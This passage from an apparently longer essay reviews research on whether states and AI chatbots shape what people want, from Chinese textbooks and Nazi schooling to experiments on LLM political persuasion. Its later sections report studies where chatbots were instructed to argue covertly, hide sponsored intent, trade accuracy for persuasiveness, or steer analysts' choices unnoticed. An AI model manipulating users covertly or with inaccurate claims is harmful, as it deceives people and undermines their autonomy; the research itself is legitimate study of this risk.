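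The benchmark is therefore more useful for flagging influence that may be a problem than for showing that influence was legitimate. To find out whether a particular influence was persuasion, someone has to read the conversations, check the claims in them, and ask whether users could have questioned those claims and heard the other side. A deliberative poll lets participants hear the other side by bringing in rival experts. Chatbot users can ask for the opposing case or try a different chatbot, but the six models moved people in much the same way, so a second chatbot may not offer a very different view.

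## Can a state teach a population what to want?

A deliberative poll lasts a weekend, but a state can give every child the same textbook for years and broadcast to their parents in the evening. Many people have this kind of influence in mind when they say that power forms wants. Like the influence of Saltmere's newspaper, it is hard to measure because once it has reached everyone, nobody is left to serve as a baseline.

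Researchers have therefore looked for accidents of history, such as a reform that reached some provinces before others, a border that divided a country, or a transmitter that covered one town but not the next. Even then, survey answers may change because people want something new, because they want the same things but believe something new about the world, or because they have only learned what they are supposed to say.

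### A new politics textbook in China

Between 2004 and 2010, China's provinces introduced a new high school curriculum that the government openly meant to shape pupils' political views. Provinces switched in different years, and only for pupils just starting high school, so pupils one year apart in the same province studied different politics textbooks. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) used these differences in *Curriculum and Ideology*, for which they surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University students from 29 provinces in 2013.

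They compared changes rather than levels. Suppose that trust in officials, on a scale of 1 to 5, averages 3.0 in a province's last class with the old book and 3.3 in its first class with the new one. In another province, where both classes used the same book, it goes from 3.1 to 3.2. The estimated effect of the new book is

(3.3 − 3.0) − (3.2 − 3.1) = 0.2.

The subtraction removes lasting differences between provinces and any change that affected the whole country. Richer provinces tended to switch earlier, which could have distorted the comparison, but the results hardly changed when the researchers allowed for income or for a separate trend in each province.

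Students who had used the new book trusted officials more, thought bribery less common and considered China more democratic. They were also more wary of unrestrained democracy and free markets, as the government had hoped. These attitudes shifted by about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move the median student 4 to 8 percentiles. The effects were about as large among students who had left school two or three years earlier as among recent leavers.

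Several results suggest that the students had not just learned the right answers. The most common rating for trust in local government was 3 out of 5 under both books, but the share who chose 4 rose by nearly 12 percentage points under the new one, which doesn't look like a move towards one correct answer. The new book had no effect on trust in banks, foreign investors or people in general. Pupils on the science track, for whom the politics exam mattered much less, changed in similar ways. The survey was confidential, and cautious students did not respond differently from bold ones, which makes it less likely that students had simply learned which opinions are safe to express.

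Most of the changes were in students' beliefs. Whether officials take bribes is a question of fact, and a student who comes to think they seldom do may want honest government as much as before. Some of the new material was plain information. The word "election" appeared twice in the old book and 120 times in the new one, and students who used the new one knew more about China's village elections.

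The students' behaviour gives less support to the idea that their wants changed. Those who had used the new book were less likely to have bought stocks or bonds, in line with their greater suspicion of markets, but their political participation did not differ significantly. Cantoni and colleagues point out that students in Beijing have few chances to take part in politics. They therefore used another survey, of educated Chinese adults, in which people with one standard deviation more trust in local officials were 2 percentage points less likely to have joined a demonstration. The new book raised that kind of trust by about a quarter of a standard deviation, so it might cut the chance of demonstrating by 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 percentage points. Only 3% of these adults had ever demonstrated, so that would be a fall of about a sixth. This is a guess based on a correlation, since people who trust officials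 may also have less to protest about.

The government failed in two of its aims. It wanted pupils to care more about the environment, but their views moved slightly the other way, by a statistically insignificant amount. It also wanted pupils to adopt a national identity that united the Han majority with the ethnic minorities, but the change in their views was too small to distinguish from chance.

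Only 18.6% of the students invited to the online survey answered it. Cantoni and colleagues later sent recruiters round the dormitories with a paper version, and 347 of the 446 students they approached filled it in. The results on trust and markets were similar, but those on the "wisdom of the masses" and on political activity were quite different, so the findings on these last two topics are less secure.

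### Germans who grew up under the Nazis

The Chinese students had left school only recently, but Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, looked for effects of Nazi schooling half a century later. Nazi schools taught racial hatred in every subject. Young people also had to join the Hitler Youth, and 45 of the 105 pages in its official training handbook were about racial ideology.

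The two economists used surveys from 1996 and 2006, with 5,300 respondents in 264 towns and cities. They counted respondents as committed anti-Semites if they gave one of the two most hostile answers on a seven-point scale to each of three questions, such as whether Jews have too much influence in the world. Among people not born in the 1930s, 3.6% met this standard. People born in the 1930s were 5.8 percentage points more likely to meet it, after allowing for education and other characteristics.

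These respondents were probably not repeating an official line. By 1996 German schools had taught the opposite for decades, and anyone hiding an opinion from the interviewer was more likely to hide hatred than tolerance. Some of the survey's other questions, such as how people would feel about a Jewish neighbour or a Jew marrying into the family, also measured something close to wants. On a broader measure that included these, people born in the 1930s scored 0.35 points higher on the seven-point scale than everyone else, who averaged 3.15.

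It is less certain that schools were responsible. Every German child of that generation had Nazi schooling, so the comparison is between people born in different decades, and those born in the 1930s also lived through bombing, flight and defeat. Voigtländer and Voth partly address this by using votes for anti-Semitic parties between 1890 and 1912 to measure older prejudice. They found that the 1930s generation stood out most where those parties had done well. The war could explain this only if it had embittered children most in those same places. But parents could explain it if anti-Semitic families were freer to pass on their hatred under a regime that shared it.

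Voigtländer and Voth favour schools and youth organizations over other propaganda by elimination, because the numbers of radio subscribers, cinema seats and party members in a town did not predict how far its residents born in the 1930s stood out for anti-Semitism. People born in the 1920s had more years of Nazi schooling, and they too had worse average views of Jews. Yet the men among them were not unusually likely to be committed anti-Semites. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that many of the most fanatical young men volunteered for the Waffen-SS and died. Consistent with this, fewer men of that age survived to answer the survey in places with a record of more anti-Semitic activity.

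By this strict standard, about nine in ten people born in the 1930s were not committed anti-Semites sixty years later. The regime had made committed anti-Semitism more than twice as common, which is a large effect but far from total control.

### East Germans after reunification

East Germany's communist government ruled for about 40 years and changed how people lived as well as what they heard. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schuendeln (2005) compared East and West Germans after reunification in 1990, using surveys that asked who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people who need care. In 1997, East Germans were between 14.8 and 17.8 percentage points more likely than similar West Germans to say that the state should mostly or entirely provide it. According to *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* (2006), a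 summary of the study by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, about a third of the difference arose because the East had become poorer and stood to gain from redistribution.

The East Germans' answers are better evidence of a changed want than anything in the Chinese survey, because they were about what the state ought to do. The communist government had also gone, so the East Germans had no official to please. But their answers may still depend on their belief, more common than among West Germans, that social conditions rather than effort decide how people fare. Someone who believes this has a reason to want a stronger welfare state even if she has the same values as a West German.

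Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln expected the two populations to agree within one to two generations. Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln (2023), in *Good Bye Lenin Revisited*, added a 2017 survey and found that the early convergence had mostly stalled. On care for the sick, the gap was still 9.8 points and had shrunk by only 1.5 points in 15 years. At that rate, about a tenth of a point a year, the gap would take another 98 years to close. This figure is not a forecast, but it shows how much convergence had slowed.

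They also followed 2,327 people who had answered in 1997, 2002 and 2017. Between the last two surveys, the East-West gap over state support for the unemployed fell by 6.8 points in the full sample but by only 0.5 points in this group. Most of the later convergence therefore happened because older people died and younger ones joined the survey. Meanwhile, West Germans had come to favour a larger role for the state without having lived under a communist government.

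Some of the difference passed to children who had never lived under communism. Among Germans born between 1990 and 1999, those with an East German parent were more likely to favour the state on all five questions, though the difference was statistically significant only on the question about families and, more weakly, on the one about old people. Being born in the East made no detectable difference once the researchers took parents into account. If this is right, a state that shapes what one generation wants may also shape some of what the next generation wants, without further effort.

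The comparison assumes that East and West Germans would have held the same views if the country had never been divided. *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (Becker, Mergele and Woessmann, 2020) showed that the two regions already differed before the Second World War and that about a fifth of the East's population left before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. If people who disliked a strong state were more likely to leave, those who stayed would have favoured one even without teaching.

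Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln reply that the gap was widest among older people, who had lived under communism longest, and that individuals changed their views after reunification. These changes are good evidence that living under a system affects what people want from it, at least for the years up to 2002. The age pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because the people with the widest gap, those born before 1946, were also the most able to decide for themselves whether to leave before 1961.

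Even if communism did cause the difference, it may have done so by getting people used to a state that provided for them, rather than by teaching them to want one. Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln grouped East Germans by their past relations with the regime, and found that even those who had joined the protests of 1989 and 1990 favoured state support more than West Germans did, clearly so on four of the five questions. These people had rejected the government's authority, so it seems unlikely that they had just believed its lessons. They may still have expected state support because they had never had to insure themselves privately.

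*How much does culture matter for preferences for redistribution?* (2025) points the same way. It compares East Germans with immigrants in West Germany. In 1997 East Germans differed from West Germans more than Polish immigrants did on all five questions. The Poles differed clearly from West Germans only on care for the sick, though many of them had presumably also grown up with communist schoolbooks. But people who move to a market economy are not typical of those who stay, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

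### What rulers wanted from schools

These studies cover a few unusual regimes. In *Raised to Obey* (2024), the political scientist Agustina Paglayan argues that states often built mass schooling to make people obedient. In much of Europe and Latin America, governments expanded primary schooling well before they became democratic, often after an uprising or civil war had frightened rulers. In 1833, three years after a revolution, France required communes to maintain a primary school. Chile expanded its schools after the civil war of 1859.

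This is evidence about what rulers hoped schools would do. France had another revolution in 1848, but that doesn't show the lessons failed, because most of the adults involved were too old to have attended the new schools.

Anja Neundorf and colleagues' Varieties of Indoctrination dataset makes it easier to compare countries. It records experts' judgements of how far governments in about 160 countries have controlled what schools teach and what the media report since 1945. It includes democracies, since they also teach children to value their political system. The scores measure control and effort, so a government can score high whether or not it persuades people. Finding out whether it does takes a study like the one in China.

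More schooling can have the opposite effect from the one Paglayan's rulers wanted. Willa Friedman and colleagues studied a randomized scholarship programme in Kenya that led more girls to attend secondary school and made the young women less accepting of domestic violence and political authority. The programme added no new political lessons, so the study measured the effect of schooling itself, whereas Cantoni and colleagues measured the effect of changing a textbook.

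### Broadcasts that reached some places and not others

Radio and television let researchers make a different comparison, between places that receive a signal and similar places that don't. Studies of broadcasting often report a persuasion rate, which is the share of people who changed their minds among those who didn't already agree. If 60% of a town would support a policy without hearing a broadcast and 64% do after hearing it, the persuasion rate is 4 / 40, or 10%.

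Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya studied Russia's parliamentary election of 1999. NTV was then the only national television channel independent of the government, and about three-quarters of the population could receive it. Where NTV was available, the pro-government party did almost 9 percentage points worse than in comparable places without it, and the main opposition parties did about 6 points better. Cantoni and colleagues report that this research found a persuasion rate of 8% for NTV's message in favour of the opposition parties and 65% for its message against the government's party. The median persuasion rate for the Chinese textbook was also 8%.

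The 65% is remarkable, but the government's party was only a few months old, so few voters can have been deeply attached to it. A vote is also a choice between the candidates on offer, so someone who learns from NTV that a party is corrupt may vote against it without any change in what she wants. The result still matters because it implies that part of the state channels' influence on voters depended on the absence of a rival. A state-controlled company took over NTV in 2001.

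Maja Adena and colleagues studied how radio affected support for the Nazis in Germany before and after Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. Until then, the government had kept the Nazis largely off the air and broadcast news hostile to them, and the Nazi vote grew more slowly where reception was good. Hitler's government took over the stations, and by the election of March 1933, five weeks after he became chancellor, radio was increasing the Nazi vote. It later helped the party recruit members.

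Five weeks is a very short time to form a want, and many listeners had probably learned who was winning and adjusted, much as the residents in Kuran's model join an opposition once enough others have. Radio also encouraged anti-Semitic acts, such as denunciations of Jews, but mainly in places with a history of anti-Semitism. In places with little such history, broadcasts seem to have reduced these acts.

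Voigtländer and Voth found no sign that radio mattered, but they measured the lasting attitudes of people who had been children at the time, whereas Adena and colleagues measured how adults voted and behaved during the broadcasts. Radio may have prompted adults to act on prejudices they already had but done little to form prejudices in children.

### Beijing students and the uncensored internet

In all of these cases, someone added or replaced an influence, whereas Chen and Yang (2019) removed one. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, they gave university students in Beijing free tools to bypass China's internet censorship and followed them for 18 months, while a control group kept the ordinary censored internet. The experiment ran from 2015 to 2017, according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a research brief from Stanford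 University's SCCEI.

Access alone did not lead the students to seek out politically sensitive news. But Chen and Yang also spent four months encouraging some of them to visit blocked Western news sites, and these students went on reading more such news after the encouragement ended. Their knowledge, beliefs, attitudes and intended behaviour changed substantially, and the changes lasted. They passed on only a little of what they had learned to other students.

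This study has the strongest design of those here because it used random assignment. Its evidence is mostly about beliefs, since the students' attitudes changed along with what they knew. That suggests their earlier opinions had depended partly on not knowing what the censors left out, though a Western newspaper also influences its readers, so they are not a neutral baseline.

The experiment does show a change in one want: students who had shown no interest in foreign news kept looking for it once they had tried it. This is close to Connolly's test, in which people choose after experiencing both options. But this doesn't show that the government had created their earlier indifference. Plenty of people with an uncensored internet ignore foreign news too, and some students may have been afraid or may have distrusted Western outlets.

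If people are indifferent to what a state censors, the state benefits whatever caused their indifference, and it doesn't need to make them dislike what it hides. Using a simple model, Chen and Yang calculated that China's censorship could survive even if many citizens gained free access, because few would look for sensitive news and those who did would tell few others.

### Failures, backlash and Mercier's objection

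States have often failed to teach even captive audiences what to want. During the Second World War, Carl Hovland and colleagues tested the films that the American army showed recruits to explain why they were fighting. The soldiers learned facts and changed some of their opinions about the war, but they were no keener to serve.

Coercion can produce the opposite of what a state wants. After the First World War, several American states banned German from schools to assimilate the children of German immigrants. The economist Vasiliki Fouka compared children who were of school age during the bans in Indiana and Ohio with those who were slightly older or lived across the border. The affected German-Americans were later more likely to marry within their group and give their children German names, and less likely to volunteer in the Second World War. These are choices about how to live, so they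 are better evidence of what people wanted than survey answers would be. They also show that a policy can form wants that no official intended.

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks such failures are normal. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that humans could not have come to depend on communication if they believed whatever others told them, since liars would have exploited them. People therefore check a message against what they already believe, look at the reasons for it and judge whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning. On his account, propaganda mostly succeeds when it tells people what they already think or gives them an excuse for what they already want to do.

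The German evidence on schooling and radio supports him, because both had the most effect where anti-Semitism was already common. This counts against a strong version of Lukes's claim. A regime that can only amplify existing hatred has less power over what people want than one that can create it, although amplifying it was enough to do terrible harm.

The Chinese textbook is harder for Mercier to explain. The students knew that the Party had political reasons for what it taught, and Peking University has a reputation for liberal students who criticize the government. Yet the book changed their views, and Cantoni and colleagues could not detect a smaller effect among those who followed foreign media. Mercier could answer that the students had good reason to trust their teachers, who were right about most things, and that many of the book's claims about courts and elections were plausible.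 That is a reasonable answer, but it concedes that people who check carefully will still go wrong if the same government supplies both the claim and most of what they can check it against.

This explains why monopoly seems to matter more than skill. NTV's effect in 1999 suggests that a single rival can undo much of a state's persuasion. A monopoly can work without being complete if people don't look for the alternatives, and most of the Beijing students didn't. A censor's influence may also extend to places where it has no monopoly, because text from state media now turns up in the training data of foreign chatbots.

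The evidence that children are easier to influence than adults is weaker than people usually assume. The most durable effect in any of these studies is among Germans who were children under the Nazis, and children have few earlier beliefs to check a lesson against. But nobody has taught children and adults the same lessons and compared them decades later. Adults also changed quickly in Germany in 1933 and in Russia in 1999, and the East Germans who differed most from West Germans had spent much of their adult lives under communism. The effects on children may last longer without being larger.

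All of these methods can also miss the kind of influence that interested Lukes most. Cantoni and colleagues compared a new textbook with an old one, both approved by the Communist Party. If both books taught pupils that the Party's rule was natural, the comparison could not measure the effect of that lesson, however large. It would also miss any influence from families, newspapers and teachers that was the same in every province. So even if the new book had only a small effect, the whole system could have had a large effect, or none beyond the book's.

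## Can AI change minds when it sets out to?

If a state teaches everyone the same lesson for years, researchers have nobody who missed it to compare them with. Chatbot experiments do have a comparison group, because researchers decide at random who talks to a model, but the conversation usually lasts only a few minutes.

In the usual experiment, a paid participant rates their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanges messages with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rates the policy again. A control group has no conversation or chats about something unrelated to politics. Models change opinions in these experiments, often by more than human campaigners do. But a chatbot that argued covertly during eight weeks of everyday use had almost no effect.

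### Which levers matter

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, December 2025) reports the largest set of experiments. British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. The paper gives its sample as 76,977, but Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, puts it at more than 42,000 people, probably because many of them had more than one conversation.

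Talking to a model changed opinions more than reading a text by the same model. OpenAI's GPT-4o was 2.94 points more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, an advantage of 41%. That implies the message shifted opinions by about 7 points and the conversation by about 10. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

The researchers then varied one thing at a time to see what made a model more persuasive.

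| Change | Extra effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power used to train the model | 1.59 |
| A later version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different further training | 3.50 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, in models with public weights | 2.32 |
| The same, in leading commercial models | 0.63 |
| An instruction to supply facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
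| Information about the person | 0.43 |

The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change it most. This raised the effect of a small version of Llama from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the 2024 version of GPT-4o. People can run models of that size on a laptop, so this kind of influence would not be limited to the companies with the largest models.

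Personalization added little to AI's persuasiveness. The researchers gave some models a person's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on age, gender, party and similar details, but no method added more than a point. Similarly, the science writer Karina Petrova (2026) reports in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* that customized messages did no better than a single basic argument at moderating people's political views. Longer dialogues did no better either, which conflicts with the advantage Hackenburg's team found for conversation.

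These tests do not refute Yeung's argument about hypernudges, which learn from a person's behaviour over months. They also measure only how much prior information about a person adds to a conversation's persuasive effect, and any conversation already adapts to what the person says.

### Facts by the dozen

Each model in the Science experiments received one of eight strategies at random. The instruction to supply facts worked best, at 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on long, sympathetic listening, both did worse than the basic instruction, despite their strong reputation among campaigners.

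When told to supply facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the strategies, each extra claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. But there were only eight strategies, they differed in more than the number of claims, and the interval around the correlation was very wide (0.05 to 0.99).

Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the claims and found that not all were true, and that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. At 25 claims in a conversation of average length, a reader sees one every 22 seconds. The reader can reject any of them but has no time to look them up, which makes it hard to call the result persuasion in the strict sense, even where no single claim is a lie.

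### Candidates and campaign advertisements

Opinions about a policy may be easier to change than loyalty to a candidate. Hause Lin and colleagues tested loyalty in a study that Nature also published in December 2025. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes the study's American experiment, in which 2,306 citizens talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The researchers told them it was an AI system. The median conversation lasted about six minutes. In conversations about policy, the pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump's supporters almost 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris's supporters 2.3 points towards him.

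In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition supporters by up to 10 points before the 2025 elections, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). About one in ten respondents in those countries changed their voting intention, compared with one in 25 in the United States. Most Americans had presumably made up their minds about Trump years earlier. About a third of the effect in the United States remained after a month.

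PsyPost reports that the chatbots lost more than half their effect when the researchers barred them from using facts and evidence. Most of the claims the researchers checked were accurate, but chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more false ones. David Rand, a senior author of both papers, thought this probably reflected the text the models had learned from.

AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* puts the pro-Harris effect at roughly four times that of the average advertisement tested in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. Rand told Scientific American that it was "not a huge effect". Both can be right, because political advertisements have very little effect. But the comparison is between experiments with different participants and settings.

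Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots directly with campaign-style videos. In August 2025 they randomly assigned Americans to watch a nonpolitical video, watch a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds, or talk to a chatbot. Both the political video and the chatbot argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The video raised the share of people who agreed by 13.5 percentage points, and the four chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3. On a second issue, the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so the researchers used an estimate from an earlier study instead, which gave 5.9 points for the video and 13.6 for the chatbots.

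The chatbots' lead is real, but it doesn't show that they argue better. The chatbot wrote 614 words in the median conversation, several times as many as a person can say in a minute.

In November 2025 the team tested newer models, which brought the total to 19,145 participants and seven models. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. In August the gap on immigration had been modest, with 22.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 18.8 for Grok 4.

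Telling a model to use facts does not reliably make it more persuasive. Chen and colleagues copied the instruction that had worked best in the Science experiments, and in August it made no overall difference. Three models gained slightly, but the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 dropped from 17.1 points to 12.7. The quantity of information may still matter, because a model that already fills its answers with evidence has little to gain from the instruction.

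### World champions against machines

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) matched models against people who persuade for a living, which none of the studies above did. It reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included ordinary crowd workers, the winners of a three-week persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The humans and the models all persuaded by text.

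| Persuader | Effect against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The most persuasive of the 275 individual humans had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, about 4 below the AI average. Among people who initially opposed the chatbot's side, 48% ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders.

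In the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at each point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made about 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the rate in the Science experiments, those claims should have added about half a point. The debaters gained 1.0 point, but the 95% interval ran from −0.5 to 2.5, so the gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

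The debaters could not have matched the AI's output in any case, because they took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, whereas the AI produced 294 words almost at once. The researchers limited one version of the AI to replies of about 51 words, sent after about 92 seconds. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). People exchanged as many messages with the slow version as with the fast one, so the fast version's lead did not come from having more turns.

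This is the best evidence that the AI's advantage comes from supplying more information. It is not decisive, because the researchers limited length and speed together, and a reader who waits a minute and a half for two sentences may lose interest. It also counts against the idea that these models exploit some hidden weakness in human psychology, since a trick of that kind would probably work in 51 words.

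The AI was also better at getting people to act. It was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at persuading people to give real money to Save the Children. The donors may already have cared about children, so the AI may not have created a new want.

### How developers rate the risk

*GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's safety report on that model, rated its persuasion risk as low for voice and barely medium for text. The model's articles and chatbots beat articles by professional writers in only three of twelve comparisons. In spoken conversations, its effect was 65% of a human's. A machine has to speak at roughly human speed, so its advantage in text may not carry over to a phone call, though later voice models could do better.

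In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of severe risks that its safety framework tracks, and said it would rely on rules about how people may use its products. Any rating made at launch can become outdated, because a model can change while keeping its name. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, a larger gain than the Science experiments predicted from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

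### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all of these experiments, the researchers arranged a political conversation, but people mostly use chatbots for everyday tasks such as recipes and spreadsheets. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), by one of the researchers who had compared the frontier models, tested what a slanted chatbot could do in ordinary use. The preregistered field experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

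Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of the comparison group to about the 51st. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, enough to reach about the 64th percentile. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the effect was 1 percentage point for the covert argument and 21 for the open conversation. The open conversation's effect is close to what Chen and colleagues found for immigration, so the participants were no harder to persuade than those in other surveys.

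The sample size gives a rough idea of the precision. Three equal groups would have about 1,050 people each, and a plain comparison of two groups would have a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations. The true covert effect could then lie anywhere between about −0.05 and 0.12. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would narrow that range, but even 0.12 is only a third of the effect of the open conversation.

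Timing may explain part of the contrast. If the final survey came soon after the open conversation, that conversation's effect had no time to fade. If it faded as fast as the effects in the Science experiments, which kept 36–42% of their initial size after a month, it would drop to 0.13–0.15 within a month, still about four times the covert effect.

An average of 0.034 could mean that the subject came up for everyone and the covert arguments barely worked. It could also mean that the subject came up for only one person in ten and the arguments moved each of those people by 0.34, about as much as an open conversation. The average would then be small because the arguments reached few people. A slanted chatbot would have far more opportunities to persuade people on a subject they raise every day.

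Some evidence suggests that concealment weakens persuasion. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports a shopping experiment in which 61.2% of people chose a sponsored product after a chatbot actively promoted it. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, the figure dropped to 40.7%, still well above the 26.8% when the chatbot only placed sponsored products prominently.

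Openness also makes a chatbot less persuasive. In the same experiment, a "Sponsored" label and a warning lowered the figure from 61.2% to 55.5%. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested political arguments on 1,500 people in Britain and found that disclosing the intent to persuade had the same effect, while a label in the European Union's design for AI-generated content made no meaningful difference. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning before the conversation also helps people resist. But a chatbot that hides its purpose probably has to leave out most of the evidence that makes it persuasive, and in the shopping experiment, hiding the purpose reduced persuasion far more than disclosing it did.

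Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. That is a good argument about people who never discuss politics with chatbots, but some voters start the conversation themselves. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) cites a September 2026 survey in which 11% of American registered voters said they had used chatbots for information about the election.

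### Three million texts

In the American midterm elections of November 2026, campaigns tried to start such conversations by text message. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, told CBS News that it had sent over 3 million texts, which led to over 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2%. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 and got about 400 conversations, or 1.7%.

In July the same firm had reported a higher response rate of 5–10% to KERA News (*Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI*, 2026). The figures are compatible if many people replied only once, perhaps to ask the firm to stop, or received several texts.

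In the Nature study, one in 25 American participants changed their voting intentions. If those 35,000 conversations changed votes at the same rate, that would be 1,400 votes, or about one for every 2,100 texts. This estimate could be too high, because people who answer a campaign may already support it and because these effects fade. It could also be too low for the 10–20% of people who, according to the firm, stayed in the conversation for at least an hour, far longer than anyone did in the experiments.

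Simon argues that getting people's attention is the hard part. He cites an estimate that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. Generating the words costs almost nothing, so a saving of only a quarter to a half suggests that most of the money goes on finding people who will read them.

The midterms were also a poor test of how persuasive the technology can be. Convos, which supplies these chatbots, limits them to campaign-approved material and advises campaigns to open with a sentence and a question. Vector trains its chatbots in deep canvassing, one of the methods that did worse than simply telling a model to persuade. Short messages with a restricted set of facts lack most of what made the models better than the debaters. Campaigns accepted these limits because a chatbot that invents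 a claim can embarrass a candidate, and few people want to read a 294-word message from a stranger on their phone.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if anyone could buy superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, and that they are not. This is fair evidence against very large effects but weaker evidence against small ones, because nobody can observe how the same election would have gone without chatbots.

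Other uses of AI in the campaign are even harder to judge by the election result. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* (2026) reports that sponsors, mostly Republican, spent over $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, and that the Democrats won by a landslide. But the Republicans might have done worse without the ads, and a video cannot answer a viewer's questions. The article's evidence on foreign operations supports Simon more directly, since three networks of accounts linked to China got most of their attention on X from within their own circles.

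### One issue, eight weeks

Lukes's third dimension is supposed to work over years, so it matters whether small effects add up. If a shift of 0.034 standard deviations recurred every eight weeks and never faded, it would come to about 0.22 in a year. If it faded at a steady rate that left 40% after one month, 16% would be left after two. The total would then stop growing where each new shift only replaced what had faded:

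0.034 / (1 − 0.16) ≈ 0.04.

The same small effect could therefore lead to a large change in a few years or to almost none, depending on how much of it lasts. Nobody knows how much does, because the follow-ups in these studies stopped after about a month and tracked the effect of open conversations.

Kalla's experiment was also a hard case for the chatbot, which had to argue against a view people already held. The residents of Saltmere, by contrast, learned about the beach as children, before they had an opinion to defend. Influencing people on many issues at once might also work differently. If a chatbot slanted its answers on taxes, wages and trade, each answer could make the others more believable, but people would also have more chances to notice the slant. A test on a single policy can't show which effect would matter more.

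Like most persuasion experiments, these mostly measure opinions rather than wants. The models apparently change opinions by supplying facts, or claims that look like facts. Ruth, the hotel cleaner, might turn against the fence after six minutes with a chatbot that explained the company's accounts, but she would still want a winter wage and a clean beach.

Another limit is that Kalla compared people who used a slanted chatbot with people who used an unmodified one. This isolates the effect of the covert argument, but it can't measure any effect that ordinary chatbots had on the opinions of both groups.

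## Influence that users neither asked for nor noticed

Kalla's slanted chatbot hardly changed people's views on a subject that came up only in passing. Other experiments have found much larger effects when the slant concerned the task people were working on, such as how to analyse some figures or what to write about the death penalty. Many people in these studies, who had wanted help with their work, adopted the assistant's preference and believed it was their own.

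### The coin-flip trial

When experts work with an AI agent, people usually assume that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert makes the decisions that matter, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* with 50 analysts experienced in working out causes from data. The analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative whose board wanted a productivity gain of about 3–4%. Each analyst had to recommend extending the programme to every farm, ending it, or compromising on a one-year trial.

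To estimate the gain, the analysts had to make four choices, each with two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options, and OBOZ.UA's *ШІ непомітно маніпулює нашими рішеннями* gives the share of analysts who chose the option their agent favoured.

| Choice | One option | The other option | Chose the agent's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield for the money spent on running the farm | 92% |
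| How to weight the farms | All equally | By how much they produce | 90% |
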